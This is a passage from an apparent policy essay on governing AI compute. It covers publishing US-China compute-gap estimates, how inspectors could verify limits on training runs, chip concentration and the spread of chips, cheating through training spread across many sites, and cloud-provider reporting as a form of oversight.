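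Publishing estimates of the gap can make cooperation harder, because a gap that looks small gives Americans a reason to hurry and one that looks large gives China a reason to. Alexander mentions the argument that too great an American lead might move chip self-sufficiency from about fifth place among China's national priorities to first. He rejects this as a reason to sell China chips, because selling them would mean keeping the lead small now to have a bigger one later.

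Both governments will estimate the compute gap between the United States and China even if nobody publishes estimates, and some of their estimates will be bad, so keeping quiet about the gap would not prevent a race. Official Chinese figures, for example, put China ahead of the United States in total computing power. Public estimates with honest uncertainty ranges at least give each government something to check its fears against.

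### Verifying an agreement

If the United States and China did agree to limit training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that Brussels is also hoping for a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. Scher and Thiergart examine how inspectors could verify a limit on training compute against a government that was trying to cheat:

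1. They find the chips. Inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, or the chips themselves prove where they are by how quickly they respond to servers in known places.
2. They rule out chips and sites that could not support a large run.
3. They check what the remaining chips are doing. A data centre keeps a register of its work, and inspectors re-run samples of it in a facility that both sides trust.
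4. They add up the chip-hours that nobody has verified and show that too few are left for a forbidden run.

Physical inspections could start immediately, but most of the technical methods would need years of research first. One of the more promising methods limits the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones can still run a model that answers users' questions, but it cannot exchange data with other groups fast enough to take part in a big training run.

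A compute limit is harder to verify in a country with more chips, because inspectors have to account for a larger share of them. If the limit is 10^27 FLOP, 80,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent utilisation could exceed it in a year. That is 4 per cent of the 1.9 million that China had at the end of 2025 and 0.5 per cent of the nearly 16 million in the United States. Inspectors would therefore have to account for 96 per cent of China's chips and 99.5 per cent of America's. Both shares would rise as stocks grow.

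Present estimates are nowhere near this accurate. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips in China is enough for 16 forbidden runs a year. An error of this size hardly affects a threshold in California, but it would make an agreement with China impossible to verify until inspectors had counted the chips.

An agreement is easier to reach because few countries have large amounts of compute. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating chips, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments that must take part. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of notable models. But chips are more widely spread than large training runs. If 72 per cent of chips are in the United States and 10 per cent in China, the remaining 18 per cent come to about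 4 million H100-equivalents, enough for 50 runs a year of 10^27 FLOP each. At least Malaysia would also have to join the agreement, because Chinese companies already rent so many chips there.

Training across many sites would make it easier to cheat on an agreement that limits training runs. Developers otherwise have little reason to split up a large run, but a government that wanted to hide one would have a reason. Scher and Thiergart think that sites with as few as 5,000 chips could matter. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would take about 60 such sites, or 120 if the slower links between them halved utilisation. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, six sites would be enough to reach it. This is one reason they prefer to track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres.

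Newcomers add to the number of developers that inspectors have to watch. At least ten came within a factor of ten of the record for training compute in the two years after GPT-4. Better algorithms also make smaller runs more capable, so a compute limit lasting several years would have to fall over time, which would bring in still more developers. On the other hand, most newcomers rent their chips from a small number of companies.

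### Oversight and the concentration of power

When compute has only a few large holders, it is easier to inspect, but those holders have a great deal of power. Akimitsu cites researchers who argue that compute is unusually easy to govern because officials can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, and because so few companies make it. He also thinks durable economic power tends to entrench itself, and cites work on how companies use market power to gain political influence, which they then use to protect their position.

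Competition law can do little about the most concentrated parts of the supply chain. Lithography machines, advanced packaging and refined gallium each come mostly from a single company or country, often outside the jurisdiction of the authorities that would want to break up that concentration. Governments compete for control of these chokepoints with export controls and industrial policy. Those tools give power to whichever government controls the chokepoint, and other countries may not trust it to use that power only for safety.

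The conflict is less severe than it looks, because inspectors can oversee many developers as long as they know where the chips are. Five American companies own about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and they rent much of it out. If cloud companies had to report any customer whose chip-hours approached a limit, a government could monitor hundreds of developers through a few cloud companies. Newcomers could still enter the market, and a start-up's large run would be visible from its rental contract.

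Such a system would give cloud companies detailed knowledge of their customers' plans, and Google already competes with companies that rent its chips. The reports should therefore go to a public agency, with strict limits on who at the cloud company can see them. The system would also miss a developer that owns its data centres, as xAI did when it set the record, and a national project like the one in the AI Futures Project's scenario. A national project would be easier to find than any other kind of developer, but it might be the hardest to inspect because the government running it would also decide whether to let inspectors in.
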